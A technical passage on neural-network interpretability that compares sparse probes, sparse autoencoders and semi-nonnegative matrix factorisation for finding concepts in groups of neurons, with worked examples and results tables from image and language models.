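The 3.6-point difference in accuracy between ResNet50 and VGG16 has a similar problem, because the success rate by elimination varies between networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found a rate of 60.0 per cent for ResNet50 but only 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Zimmermann and colleagues had ranked ResNet50 above this transformer, at 83 per cent against 80. Subtracting these elimination rates as baselines reverses the order, with 23 points for ResNet50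 and 27 for the transformer. Without a baseline for VGG16, the difference is weak evidence that ResNet50 is more interpretable. Comparing neurons with directions within one network is safer, because the images and the network are the same.

### Beyond convolutional networks

Both studies cover only convolutional networks. Colin and colleagues chose them partly because CRAFT needs non-negative activations, which ReLU guarantees. Vision transformers generally use smoother nonlinearities that produce some negative values, so CRAFT doesn't apply to them directly.

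Sparse autoencoders don't have this restriction, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* used them to find directions in the final layers of six vision transformers. Participants saw examples of what activated a direction, including heatmaps of the relevant regions, and then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for ViT-B, a transformer trained on labelled images. People were most confident when they described DINOv2's directions in words, even though these were the hardest to locate, so the impression that a direction's top images make sense is a poor substitute for this kind of test.

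The scores show that people can understand many learned directions in transformers. But the study did not test the transformers' own neurons, so it does not show whether the directions are any clearer.

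## Finding the few neurons that signal a given concept

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can search with labels instead of an interpretability score. The researcher collects inputs, labels each one according to whether it contains the concept, and records the layer's activations. The task is then to find the k neurons whose weighted sum best predicts the label. This classifier, a *sparse probe*, predicts that the concept is present when

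w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_k a_k + b > 0

where a₁ to a_k are the activations of the chosen neurons, and training sets the weights and the offset b. Repeating the search with larger values of k shows how many neurons the probe needs. If one neuron predicts the label as well as fifty do, the concept may have a neuron of its own.

Gurnee and colleagues developed this method for language models. They score each probe on text that it wasn't trained on, using the F1 score. F1 combines *precision*, the share of the probe's detections that are correct, with *recall*, the share of real cases that it detects:

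F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Ways to choose the neurons

The simplest methods score every neuron separately and keep the top k. *Mean difference* subtracts a neuron's average activation on inputs without the concept from its average on inputs with it. The *F-statistic* also accounts for how much the activations vary within each group. A third score is the *mutual information* between the activation and the label. All three ignore overlap between neurons, so they can choose two that carry the same information.

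Other methods consider the neurons together. One trains a probe on all of them with an L1 penalty and keeps the k neurons with the largest weights. Another, *adaptive thresholding*, trains a probe on a large set of neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest, and repeats. Testing many values of k this way takes little compute.

*Optimal sparse probing* looks for the best possible set of k neurons. The algorithm keeps a lower bound on the error of every such set. It trains a classifier on the set with the lowest bound and uses the result to tighten the bounds on the others. Once no bound is lower than the error of the best classifier found so far, no other set can have a lower error.

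Gurnee and colleagues then train a new classifier on the neurons each method chose, so the comparison depends only on which neurons were chosen. The table gives each method's running time and its average F1 score across models and concepts, using the best layer for each.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
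| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

The simplest method scores nearly as well as the most elaborate one. The "optimal" method even scores lower than the L1 penalty at k = 8, because its guarantee of optimality is limited. It searched only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences. There are about 537 million ways to choose 8 neurons from 50, and the search often hit its one-minute time limit. The guarantee also applies to the training data, while the scores come from new text.

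Eight random neurons reach 0.755, so a fairly high score doesn't show that a probe has found anything special.

In this comparison, mean difference beats the L1 penalty with one or two neurons but does worse with three or more. The better choice depends on the data, though. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeated the test with correlated concepts and found the opposite order. The L1 penalty did better with few neurons, and mean difference generally overtook it between 5 and 10.

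An accurate probe may also miss other suitable neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, trained L1 probes on all 348,160 feed-forward neurons of Gemma 3 4B to distinguish questions the model answered correctly ten times out of ten from those it always got wrong. On biomedical questions, eight neurons were enough for an AUC of 0.974. But across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had left out.

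When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and repeated the search, they got partly different neurons. The average overlap between two selections, the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, was between 0.45 and 0.69. For two sets of ten neurons, 0.45 means about six in common. An L1 penalty barely distinguishes between two nearly identical neurons, so random variation in the sample can determine which one is selected. The probe shows that a few neurons are enough to predict the label, but other neurons might do just as well.

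### How many filters a visual concept needs

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) had earlier done a similar search in image networks, mainly AlexNet, using the same labelled images as Zhou and colleagues. For each concept, they trained a classifier on all the filters (channels) in a layer, kept the F filters with the largest absolute weights, and trained a new classifier on those.

They also trained probes to mark *where* in an image a concept appears. At each position, a filter counts as on if its activation there is among the top 0.5 per cent of its values across the dataset. The probe then uses a weighted sum of the filters that are on to determine whether the position belongs to the concept.

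In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 filters, the number needed depended on the task and the kind of concept.

| Task | Concepts | Filters at which performance peaked or levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Marking where | Materials, object parts | 8 |
| Marking where | Objects | 16 |
| Marking where | Colours | 128 |
| Deciding whether present | Scenes | About 15 |
| Deciding whether present | Most other categories | By 50 |

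Eight filters are few enough to inspect, but 128 are too many, since they make up half the layer. Even the smaller counts are approximate. For materials and object parts, performance fell when the probe could use more than eight filters. Ideal training would have given the extra filters a weight of zero, so the fall reflects a training failure, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to unstable learning on these difficult categories.

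Using all the filters in that layer did at least as well as using the best single filter for 75.7 per cent of concepts when marking where the concept appeared in an image, and for 88.1 per cent when deciding whether it was present. Many of the exceptions probably came from overfitting. Of the 133 concepts whose presence the combination was worse at detecting, 103 had at most 20 positive training images.

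Individual filters also contributed to several concepts. One helped to detect sheep, horses and cows, and seemed to respond to the torso of a farm animal. This filter may have a single meaning that is broader than any of the three labels, so contributing to several concepts doesn't by itself make a filter polysemantic.

### Word pairs in language models

Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts came from ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people. The clearest evidence for combinations of neurons came from 21 word pairs, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words.

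The model receives such a pair as two tokens, so some layer has to detect that they belong together. For each pair, Gurnee and colleagues collected passages ending in that pair and others ending in a pair that shares only one of its words. Because of the second set, a neuron that responds to "security" in any context does not score well.

In early layers, many single neurons separated a pair from its near misses almost perfectly, but they responded to many unrelated phrases on a wider range of text. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but in 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe".

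Gurnee and colleagues added the activations of three polysemantic neurons that all responded to "social security". The sum separated this pair of tokens almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. They believe this was the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model.

Adding neurons together helps because they are unlikely to all respond to the same unrelated word pair. Suppose a layer has to distinguish 10,000 word pairs, and each neuron responds to a random 1 per cent of them. A neuron that responds to "social security" also responds to about 100 other pairs. On average, two such neurons share only one other pair, and three share 0.01. The summed activation of three such neurons is therefore almost certain to be highest for "social security", provided that no neuron responds much more strongly to another pair.

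Word pairs suit this arrangement because only one pair can end at a given token. Two pairs therefore can't cause the confusion in the example at the start, where a car and a horse in one picture gave the same reading as a cat.

Three neurons may be fewer than the model uses. For these word pairs, one to five neurons usually stood out, but the 50 best neurons in a layer all had high F1 scores individually. These neurons also did better than the 50 best random directions, which supports looking for combinations of neurons in particular. As Gurnee and colleagues increased k, the probe's error fell steadily and then leveled off. They suggest that the value of k where this happened may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a pair.

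The networks' weights provide indirect support. Gurnee and colleagues worked out how to store n features in two dimensions and recover them exactly, if only one feature is ever present. The features' directions are evenly spaced around a circle, and their squared length α² and the bias b must satisfy

α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

For 5 features, α² is 1.45 and the bias b is −0.45; for 100 features, they are about 507 and −506. More features require larger weights and a more negative bias. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of Pythia's layers show this pattern much more strongly than later ones. However, the construction gives each feature its own output neuron, so it doesn't directly describe features that share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that something else could cause the pattern.

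By contrast, some single neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond only to one broader property of a text, such as being in French or being code in the programming language Go. One neuron responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other languages that use the same keyword. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that these neurons have only one meaning, because they could easily have missed a rare second one.

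### Larger models

To study the effect of size, Gurnee and colleagues used adaptive thresholding to reduce k from 256 to 1 in each model. The models ranged from 12,288 feed-forward neurons in 6 layers to 524,288 in 32. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach a given accuracy. The trend was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. The number of neurons needed barely changed for parts of speech and word pairs, and some simple properties of the text needed fewer neurons in the smallest models.

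They suggest two opposing causes. Larger models can learn rarer features and give some of them their own neurons, which reduces the number that a probe needs. But they can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and emphasis in online posts. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons, even though each is more specific.

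Individual neurons also mattered less in the largest model. Setting one French neuron to zero increased the prediction error on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model but by 0.2 per cent in the largest.

Part of the trend could come from the scoring method. For each concept, Gurnee and colleagues report the layer with the highest score on held-out text. The largest model has 32 layers and the smallest has 6, so the largest has more chances to get a high score partly by luck. Choosing the layer on one set of text and scoring it on another would remove this advantage.

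### Superposition, union or composition

A probe may need several neurons because the network is using superposition. Alternatively, the concept may be a *composition*, like the earlier example of living female footballers, or a *union* of narrower features, as "athlete" would be if each sport had its own neuron.

| | Superposition | Union | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | "Social security" | Athlete | Living female footballer |
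| Each neuron responds to | This pair and unrelated phrases | Players of one sport | One of the three properties |
| When the concept is present | All the neurons are active | One neuron is active | All the neurons are active |

Accuracy rises with k in every case, so a rising curve can't show which explanation is right. Suppose there are five equally common sports, each with a perfect neuron. One neuron then finds a fifth of the athletes without false alarms, for an F1 of 0.33, and five neurons reach 1. For the composition, suppose half of the people in the dataset are living, half are women and half are footballers, independently of each other. One neuron finds every living female footballer, but only a quarter of its detections are correct. This gives an F1 of 0.40, which rises to 1 with three neurons.

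Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish a union from superposition. If "athlete" is a union, a baseball player activates only the baseball neuron. If several polysemantic neurons represent "athlete" in superposition, the same group is active for every athlete. This test can't distinguish superposition from composition, because a living female footballer also activates all three neurons together.

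Inputs that activate only one of the neurons can help tell those two apart, as they do for conjunctions in image networks. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, so this kind of composition is plausible.

Interpreting the neurons requires care even then. The neurons that best identified each kind of athlete responded to almost any word connected with that athlete's sport. The one for ice hockey players seemed to respond to Canada. It predicted the label because many hockey players are Canadian or appear in text about Canada.

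Some concepts didn't seem to have a sparse representation. When a probe classified statements as true or false, its accuracy kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, at which point it reached 90 per cent in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this probe detected the model's response to an unexpected ending, not a feature for falsehood.

### Predicting a pair without representing it

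After finding that neurons matched or beat dictionary features on most other kinds of probing task, Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the word-pair test to 1,500 pairs. Each pair had 1,600 positive passages and 1,600 near misses. Half of the near misses lacked the first word and half lacked the second. They compared neurons in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B with features from Gemma Scope, a published set of transcoders for the same model.

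The neurons had a near-perfect mean AUC of 0.988. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski took the best single neuron for each pair, the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair in 0.0 per cent of cases, compared with 75.6 per cent for the best dictionary features.

These two results for neurons probably come from different probes. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't say how many neurons produced the 0.988, but it fits their results for eight neurons, which range from 0.982 to 0.991 depending on the layer. One neuron, as in the check of top examples, scores only 0.854 to 0.891, while a single dictionary feature scores 0.964 to 0.988.

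A neuron could have a perfect AUC for a concept and still respond most strongly to something else. AUC is the probability that a random positive passage gets a higher score than a random negative one, so it only measures how the neuron responds to labeled passages. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for "social security", 1 for every near miss and 20 for a certain German word. Its AUC is 1 because the test contains no German, but all its top examples in ordinary text are German.

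A combination of neurons can also detect a pair of words that none of the neurons represents individually. Suppose one neuron is active when the previous word is "social" and another when the current word is "security". The first alone has an AUC of 0.75, because it rejects half of the near misses and responds to the other half as strongly as to the pair. The sum of the two is 2 for "social security" and 1 for every near miss, so its AUC is 1. The network has detected the separate words and the probe has combined them, so high accuracy with eight neurons doesn't show that the layer represents the pair. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues added for "social security" are better evidence, because each responded to the pair and mostly didn't respond to its separate words.

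Dictionary features can have the same problem. In Qwen 3 4B, the top example contained the word pair for 0.6 per cent of neurons and 21.7 per cent of features from a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes. For an ordinary transcoder with a similar AUC, the figure was 2.6 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure how far the original model represents the word pairs that the dictionaries find.

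Neurons did much better in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides much of each feed-forward layer into small blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For neurons in these experts, the top example contained the pair in 20.1 per cent of cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that having many more neurons lets such models represent finer distinctions. Each layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 experts with 704 neurons each, or 90,112 neurons, compared with 10,240 per layer in Gemma 3 4B. The selection of experts may also help, because a neuron can respond only to tokens sent to its expert.

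The low rates for ordinary models are not evidence against sparse combinations, because Shabalin and Piotrowski checked only single neurons. If several polysemantic neurons represent "social security" together, each one may well respond most strongly to something else. A test of the combination would check whether the top examples of the neurons' *sum* contain the pair. Their result doesn't show how many of the 1,500 pairs would pass that test.

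## Features built from groups of neurons in language models

A sparse probe can find only concepts that someone has labelled. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, and researchers have used them widely to look for features in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known early comparison between an autoencoder's features and the neurons it learns them from.

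### Learned features against neurons

Their language model had a single layer with 512 feed-forward neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from this layer and focused on one with 4,096 hidden units. Of its 4,096 features, 168 did not respond to any of 100 million examples and another 292 responded to fewer than one in a million, so the researchers left both groups out of the comparison.

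One of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. Mixed neurons often look interpretable at their highest activations, so the rater saw examples from 11 evenly spaced activation levels and scored each level separately. The score reflected how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the next tokens that the unit made more likely. Across 412 ratings of 162 units, the median for features was 12, and Bricken and colleagues regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't guess what it represented.

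The rater worked on the project and may have recognised some units despite the blinding. Features also did better than neurons in an automated test. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a description of each unit and then used it to judge which tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

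Some features represented things that no single neuron seemed to represent. One responded to DNA sequences, but the neuron with the largest weight in that feature had no DNA among its top examples. Another responded to Hebrew text. The neuron most correlated with that feature had a correlation of only 0.1, and a search through the layer found no neuron with Hebrew among its top examples.

This is close to feature synergy, but synergy requires a feature to be clearer than every neuron in it, whatever those neurons represent. An autoencoder's feature can draw on all 512 neurons. If one of them responded perfectly clearly to French, for example, no combination that included it could have positive synergy.

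The features also seemed to depend on what the model had learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled model. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. In the image network that Klindt and colleagues studied, clusters were clearer than neurons even before training. The two results are compatible, because features from a scrambled language model could also be somewhat clearer than its neurons. Bricken and colleagues judged the scrambled features by eye and didn't report blinded scores for them.

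Researchers also tried to train models that wouldn't need an autoencoder, by allowing only very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons stayed polysemantic, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but for the other inputs has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training minimises the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron. No combination of neurons could distinguish A from B in this case, because both inputs produce the same activations.

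*Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) repeated the comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Another Claude model described 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the descriptions to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. For 82 per cent of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

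These features came from the residual stream, which also receives the outputs of attention layers. Those layers move information between tokens and have no feed-forward neurons. A feature that matches no neuron could therefore be a combination of neurons in one layer, a combination across many layers, or something attention produced. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of neurons directly, so their smaller experiment is better evidence about combinations within a layer.

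Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features with neurons on factual statements in Google's Gemma 2 models. They measured interpretability by the correlation between the real activations of a feature or neuron and those that a language model predicted for it. Features scored about 0.6, roughly four times the score of neurons that an earlier method had linked to the same facts. Setting one strongly active feature to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60 per cent, three times the effect of removing one neuron.

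The second comparison is uneven because removing a feature changes every neuron or coordinate it draws on, whereas removing a neuron changes only one. Chen and colleagues also describe replacing the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus the feature, so part of the damage may come from reconstruction error.

These results are compatible with Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that neurons match learned features on their strongest activations, because Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations, and neurons do worse across that range.

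### When a sparsity penalty merges features

The penalty that makes an autoencoder's features sparse may also distort them. In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024), Till considers a layer with three true features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. Ideally, an autoencoder with three hidden units would learn one feature per unit. Till argues that it may instead learn one unit for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for both together, and miss feature 3.

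Suppose the true features lie at right angles, each has a strength of 1 when present, and every direction in the dictionary has length 1. If features 1 and 2 have separate units, an input that contains both features activates each unit by 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single unit pointing halfway between the two features can reconstruct the same input with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Merging the two units therefore reduces the penalty by about 0.59λ each time the features occur together.

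The cost is that the autoencoder can no longer rebuild feature 3. Each input that contains feature 3 adds 1 to the squared error, though it also saves a penalty of λ. With λ = 0.1, merging saves 0.059 per joint occurrence of features 1 and 2 and costs 0.9 per occurrence of feature 3. It lowers the total once the pair is about 15 times as common as feature 3. (The exact figure is slightly higher, because the penalty also shrinks the amounts.)

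The autoencoder's hidden layer can produce this arrangement. If f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of the first two features, the three units are

ReLU(f₁ − f₂), ReLU(f₂ − f₁) and √2 · ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1)

Only the first is active for feature 1 alone, only the second for feature 2 alone, and only the third when both are present.

If the strengths of features 1 and 2 vary, the autoencoder may use a fourth hidden unit for another mixture of them, in different proportions, instead of for feature 3. A wider dictionary can then fill up with combinations of common features before it represents the rare ones.

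Till thinks this explains *feature splitting*, in which a wider autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features in one dictionary that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A dictionary of 512 features had one for "the" in mathematical prose, while one of 16,384 distinguished "the" in complex analysis from "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the model represents these distinctions and that a smaller dictionary summarises them. Till suggests instead that the model may have one feature for "the" and another for each subject, and that the autoencoder learns their sums.

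Interpretability scores can't distinguish one feature from the sum of two, because a description like "the word *the* in a text on topology" is clear in either case. The same problem arises with a pair of neurons whose sum responds most to red boats.

Till proposes an extra penalty on dictionary directions that lie at small angles to each other. If the true features are nearly at right angles, this should remove the merged directions without making the reconstruction much worse. A commenter tried a version of the penalty on a one-layer language model with 8,192 hidden units. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about 17 or 18 features active per token both with and without the penalty. This matches Till's prediction, but the commenter didn't report whether the new dictionary contained any features that the old one had missed.

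### Factorising activations with few neurons per feature

*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) directly restricts the number of neurons in each feature. The paper appeared at ACL, a language-processing conference, in July 2026 under the title *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*.

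Their method, SNMF, starts from a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token of text. It looks for

A ≈ ZY, with no negative entries in Y

Each column of Z is a feature, represented as a list of weights over neurons, and each column of Y lists how much of each feature one token contains. CRAFT, the method that Colin and colleagues tested on image networks, allows no negative numbers in either matrix. SNMF allows them in Z because feed-forward neurons in most language models can have negative activations, and because a feature may require a neuron's activation to be low. The amounts in Y still can't be negative, so features are never subtracted from each other.

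The search alternates between the two matrices. With Y fixed, finding the best Z is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where λ is now a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With Z fixed, the method multiplies every amount by a correction factor:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

The multiplication ⊙ and the division are both entry by entry. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and replaces the rest with zero, while [X]₋ does the same for the negative entries, with their minus signs removed. The numerator minus the denominator is ZᵀA − ZᵀZY, which is positive exactly when a larger amount would reduce the error. An amount therefore grows when it is too small and shrinks when it is too large. The factor has no negative entries, so an amount that starts positive stays nonnegative.

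At every step, SNMF also keeps only the largest p per cent of each feature's weights, by absolute value. Shafran and colleagues use p = 1 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and p = 5 for the much smaller GPT-2 Small. This leaves about 143 neurons per feature in Llama, 92 in Gemma and 154 in GPT-2. These groups are small compared with a whole layer, but far larger than the pairs and triples for which researchers have reported synergy or superposition.

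A small example shows the updates at work. It has three neurons, three tokens and one feature, and keeps the two largest weights.

| | "Monday" | "Friday" | "because" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Neuron 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the amount starts at 1 for every token, the least-squares feature is the average of the three columns, (1, −1, 0.1). Dropping the weight closest to zero gives (1, −1, 0).

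With a single feature, the update for Y uses only a token's old amount and the amount that would fit the token best. The best amount is the dot product of the feature with the token's activations, divided by the feature's squared length. It is (4 + 2)/2 = 3 for "Monday", (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 for "Friday", and −1.5 for "because". If the best amount is positive, the new amount is the geometric mean of the old amount and the best one, so "Monday" gets √(1 × 3) ≈ 1.73 and "Friday" gets √(1 × 1.5) ≈ 1.22. If the best amount is negative, the new amount is 0, as it is for "because".

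The next least-squares step gives (2.08, −1.04, 0.08), which becomes (2.08, −1.04, 0). The weights now have the right proportions, and further rounds bring the amounts to a ratio of 2 to 1. Apart from the overall scale, which is arbitrary, the result is the feature (2, −1, 0) with amounts of 2, 1 and 0.

This rebuilds neurons 1 and 2 exactly for both days. It misses the 0.3 on neuron 3, which the sparsity rule removed, and all of "because". A negative amount of the same feature could represent part of "because", but negative amounts aren't allowed, so "because" needs a second feature, such as (−3, 0, 0).

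A feature z, like any combination of neurons, corresponds exactly to a vector f = Wz in the layer's output, where W is the matrix of output weights. Researchers can use z to see which inputs involve the feature and f to change what the model writes.

### Detecting concepts in new text

Shafran and colleagues used only 200 sentences for their main experiments. They sampled 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public collection of learned features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They then extracted 100, 200, 300 or 400 features from these sentences in several layers of each model.

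To label a feature, GPT-4o-mini described what its top contexts had in common. Labels in Llama included "historical documentation" and the word "resonate" with its variations. The same model then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five unrelated ones. For every sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine between the feature and any token's activations. Their concept detection score is

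S = log(average for fitting sentences / average for unrelated sentences)

If the logarithm is natural, a score of 1 means that the average is 2.7 times as high for sentences that fit the description. More than three-quarters of SNMF features had positive scores, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the descriptions had nothing to do with their features.

The average scores for 100 features in Llama vary widely between layers. The table also gives the results of keeping more neurons.

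| Layer | Keep 1% of neurons | Keep 5% | Keep 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 2.60 | 2.51 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| 18 | 2.35 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 25 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.98 |
| 31 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Shafran and colleagues call groups containing 1 per cent of the neurons (143) optimal. Groups of this size score highest on average over the six layers, but groups containing 10 per cent (1,434) score highest in four of them. The differences are small compared with the standard deviation across features, which is mostly between 0.6 and 1.7, so the two sizes do about equally well on this test.

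SNMF's scores were similar to or higher than those of public sparse autoencoders, which other teams had trained on the outputs of feed-forward layers using far more text. SNMF also did better than sparse autoencoders with 100 hidden units that were trained for the comparison on the same 200 sentences.

Both comparisons are uneven. The public autoencoders have thousands of features, from which Shafran and colleagues drew 100 at random per layer, using descriptions from Neuronpedia. SNMF's descriptions came from sentences about a handful of chosen concepts, and Shafran and colleagues accept that better descriptions may explain part of its lead. They also trained 252 small autoencoders with different settings, but many had features that responded to almost everything or to nothing, and they think further tuning could improve them.

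A ratio can also mislead when its denominator is small. If a feature averages 0.2 on fitting sentences and 0.01 on unrelated ones, its score is 3.0. A feature that averages 0.6 and 0.2 scores only 1.1, although the gap between its averages is about twice as large. A feature with few non-zero weights may have a cosine near zero with most tokens because it excludes most of the layer's neurons. The score could therefore favour sparse features for reasons largely unrelated to their meaning.

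### Steering the model's output

A feature might respond to a concept without affecting what the model does with it. Shafran and colleagues tested this by *steering*, adding a feature to the model's activations while it generates text. They prompted the model with "I think that" and added f at seven strengths. They chose the strengths by how far each shifted the model's predictions, so that features of different sizes had comparable effects. They also subtracted f, because some features may suppress a concept. They sampled eight continuations per setting, for a total of 112 per feature.

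GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, because steering the model too strongly can produce nonsense full of relevant words. The combined scores for Llama were as follows.

| Layer | Keep 1% of neurons | Keep 5% | Keep 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 23 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

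Keeping fewer neurons gave a better average in every layer. This is the clearest evidence in the study that enforcing sparsity helps, and it suggests that many of the smaller weights are noise, at least for steering. But Shafran and colleagues tried nothing below 1 per cent, so their results don't show whether steering would keep improving down to a handful of neurons or collapse on the way. In Llama, keeping 0.1 per cent would leave 14 neurons, and keeping 0.03 per cent would leave four.

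The effects also varied widely between features. At layer 8, for example, the mean was 0.27 and the standard deviation was 0.32, meaning that many features had little effect and a few had a strong one.

SNMF steered better than both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested, in both Llama and Gemma. It often matched or beat *difference-in-means*, a method that uses labels. For each concept, difference-in-means takes 72 sentences that express it and 72 that don't, then subtracts the second set's average activation from the first's. The result also includes anything else the first set happens to share. If most sentences about historical documents are also formal, steering with the result will also push the text towards formality. SNMF can put formality in a separate feature if formality also varies independently of the topic in the text.

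Shafran and colleagues described each feature in later layers by the tokens it would promote or suppress if it went straight to the model's output. They then used steering to test whether adding the feature promoted the same concept. Some agreement is almost guaranteed near the end of the model, because little computation remains to change the feature's effect. They used this procedure for all the methods, so this built-in agreement affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

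The judge was also a language model. Shafran and colleagues compared its ratings with human ratings on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8. With so few examples, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.88. This level of agreement is high enough to compare averages over 100 features, but not to trust the score of any one feature.

All these results come from dictionaries of at most a few hundred features. Scores mostly rose with the number of features, though they fell in one layer of Gemma. Shafran and colleagues leave open whether the method works with the thousands of features that a layer would need for ordinary text. The small dictionaries also make merging likely. SNMF lacks the incentive to merge that Till describes, because it doesn't penalize the amounts. But if a layer represents more features than the dictionary can hold, the best fit will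 still combine those that occur together.

### Neurons for "Monday" and neurons for every day

Because each SNMF feature uses a limited set of neurons, researchers can check which neurons different features share. Shafran and colleagues had a language model write 200 sentences about units of time, such as minutes, weekdays and months. They factorised GPT-2's activations on these sentences, then factorised the resulting features, using fewer features at each step. Features for particular days merged into broader ones, such as a weekend feature that responded to "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend".

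The features for the seven days shared many of their strongest neurons with each other but few with randomly chosen features. The Saturday and Sunday features overlapped more with each other than with those for the other five days.

Shafran and colleagues divided these neurons into groups to see what they do. The *core* neurons appear in the features for all seven days, and each day also has *exclusive* neurons that appear only in its own feature. The researchers amplified one group at a time in GPT-2 Large, again after the words "I think that", and recorded the change in the *logit* of each day's name. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities.

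| Neurons amplified | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday only | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Wednesday only | −2.7 | −3.2 | 2.5 | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Friday only | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.6 | 1.3 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
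| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.6 |
| Core | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The core neurons raised all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day's exclusive neurons raised that day and lowered the other days in 40 of 42 cases. In the other two, Thursday's neurons slightly raised Wednesday and Saturday's slightly raised Sunday.

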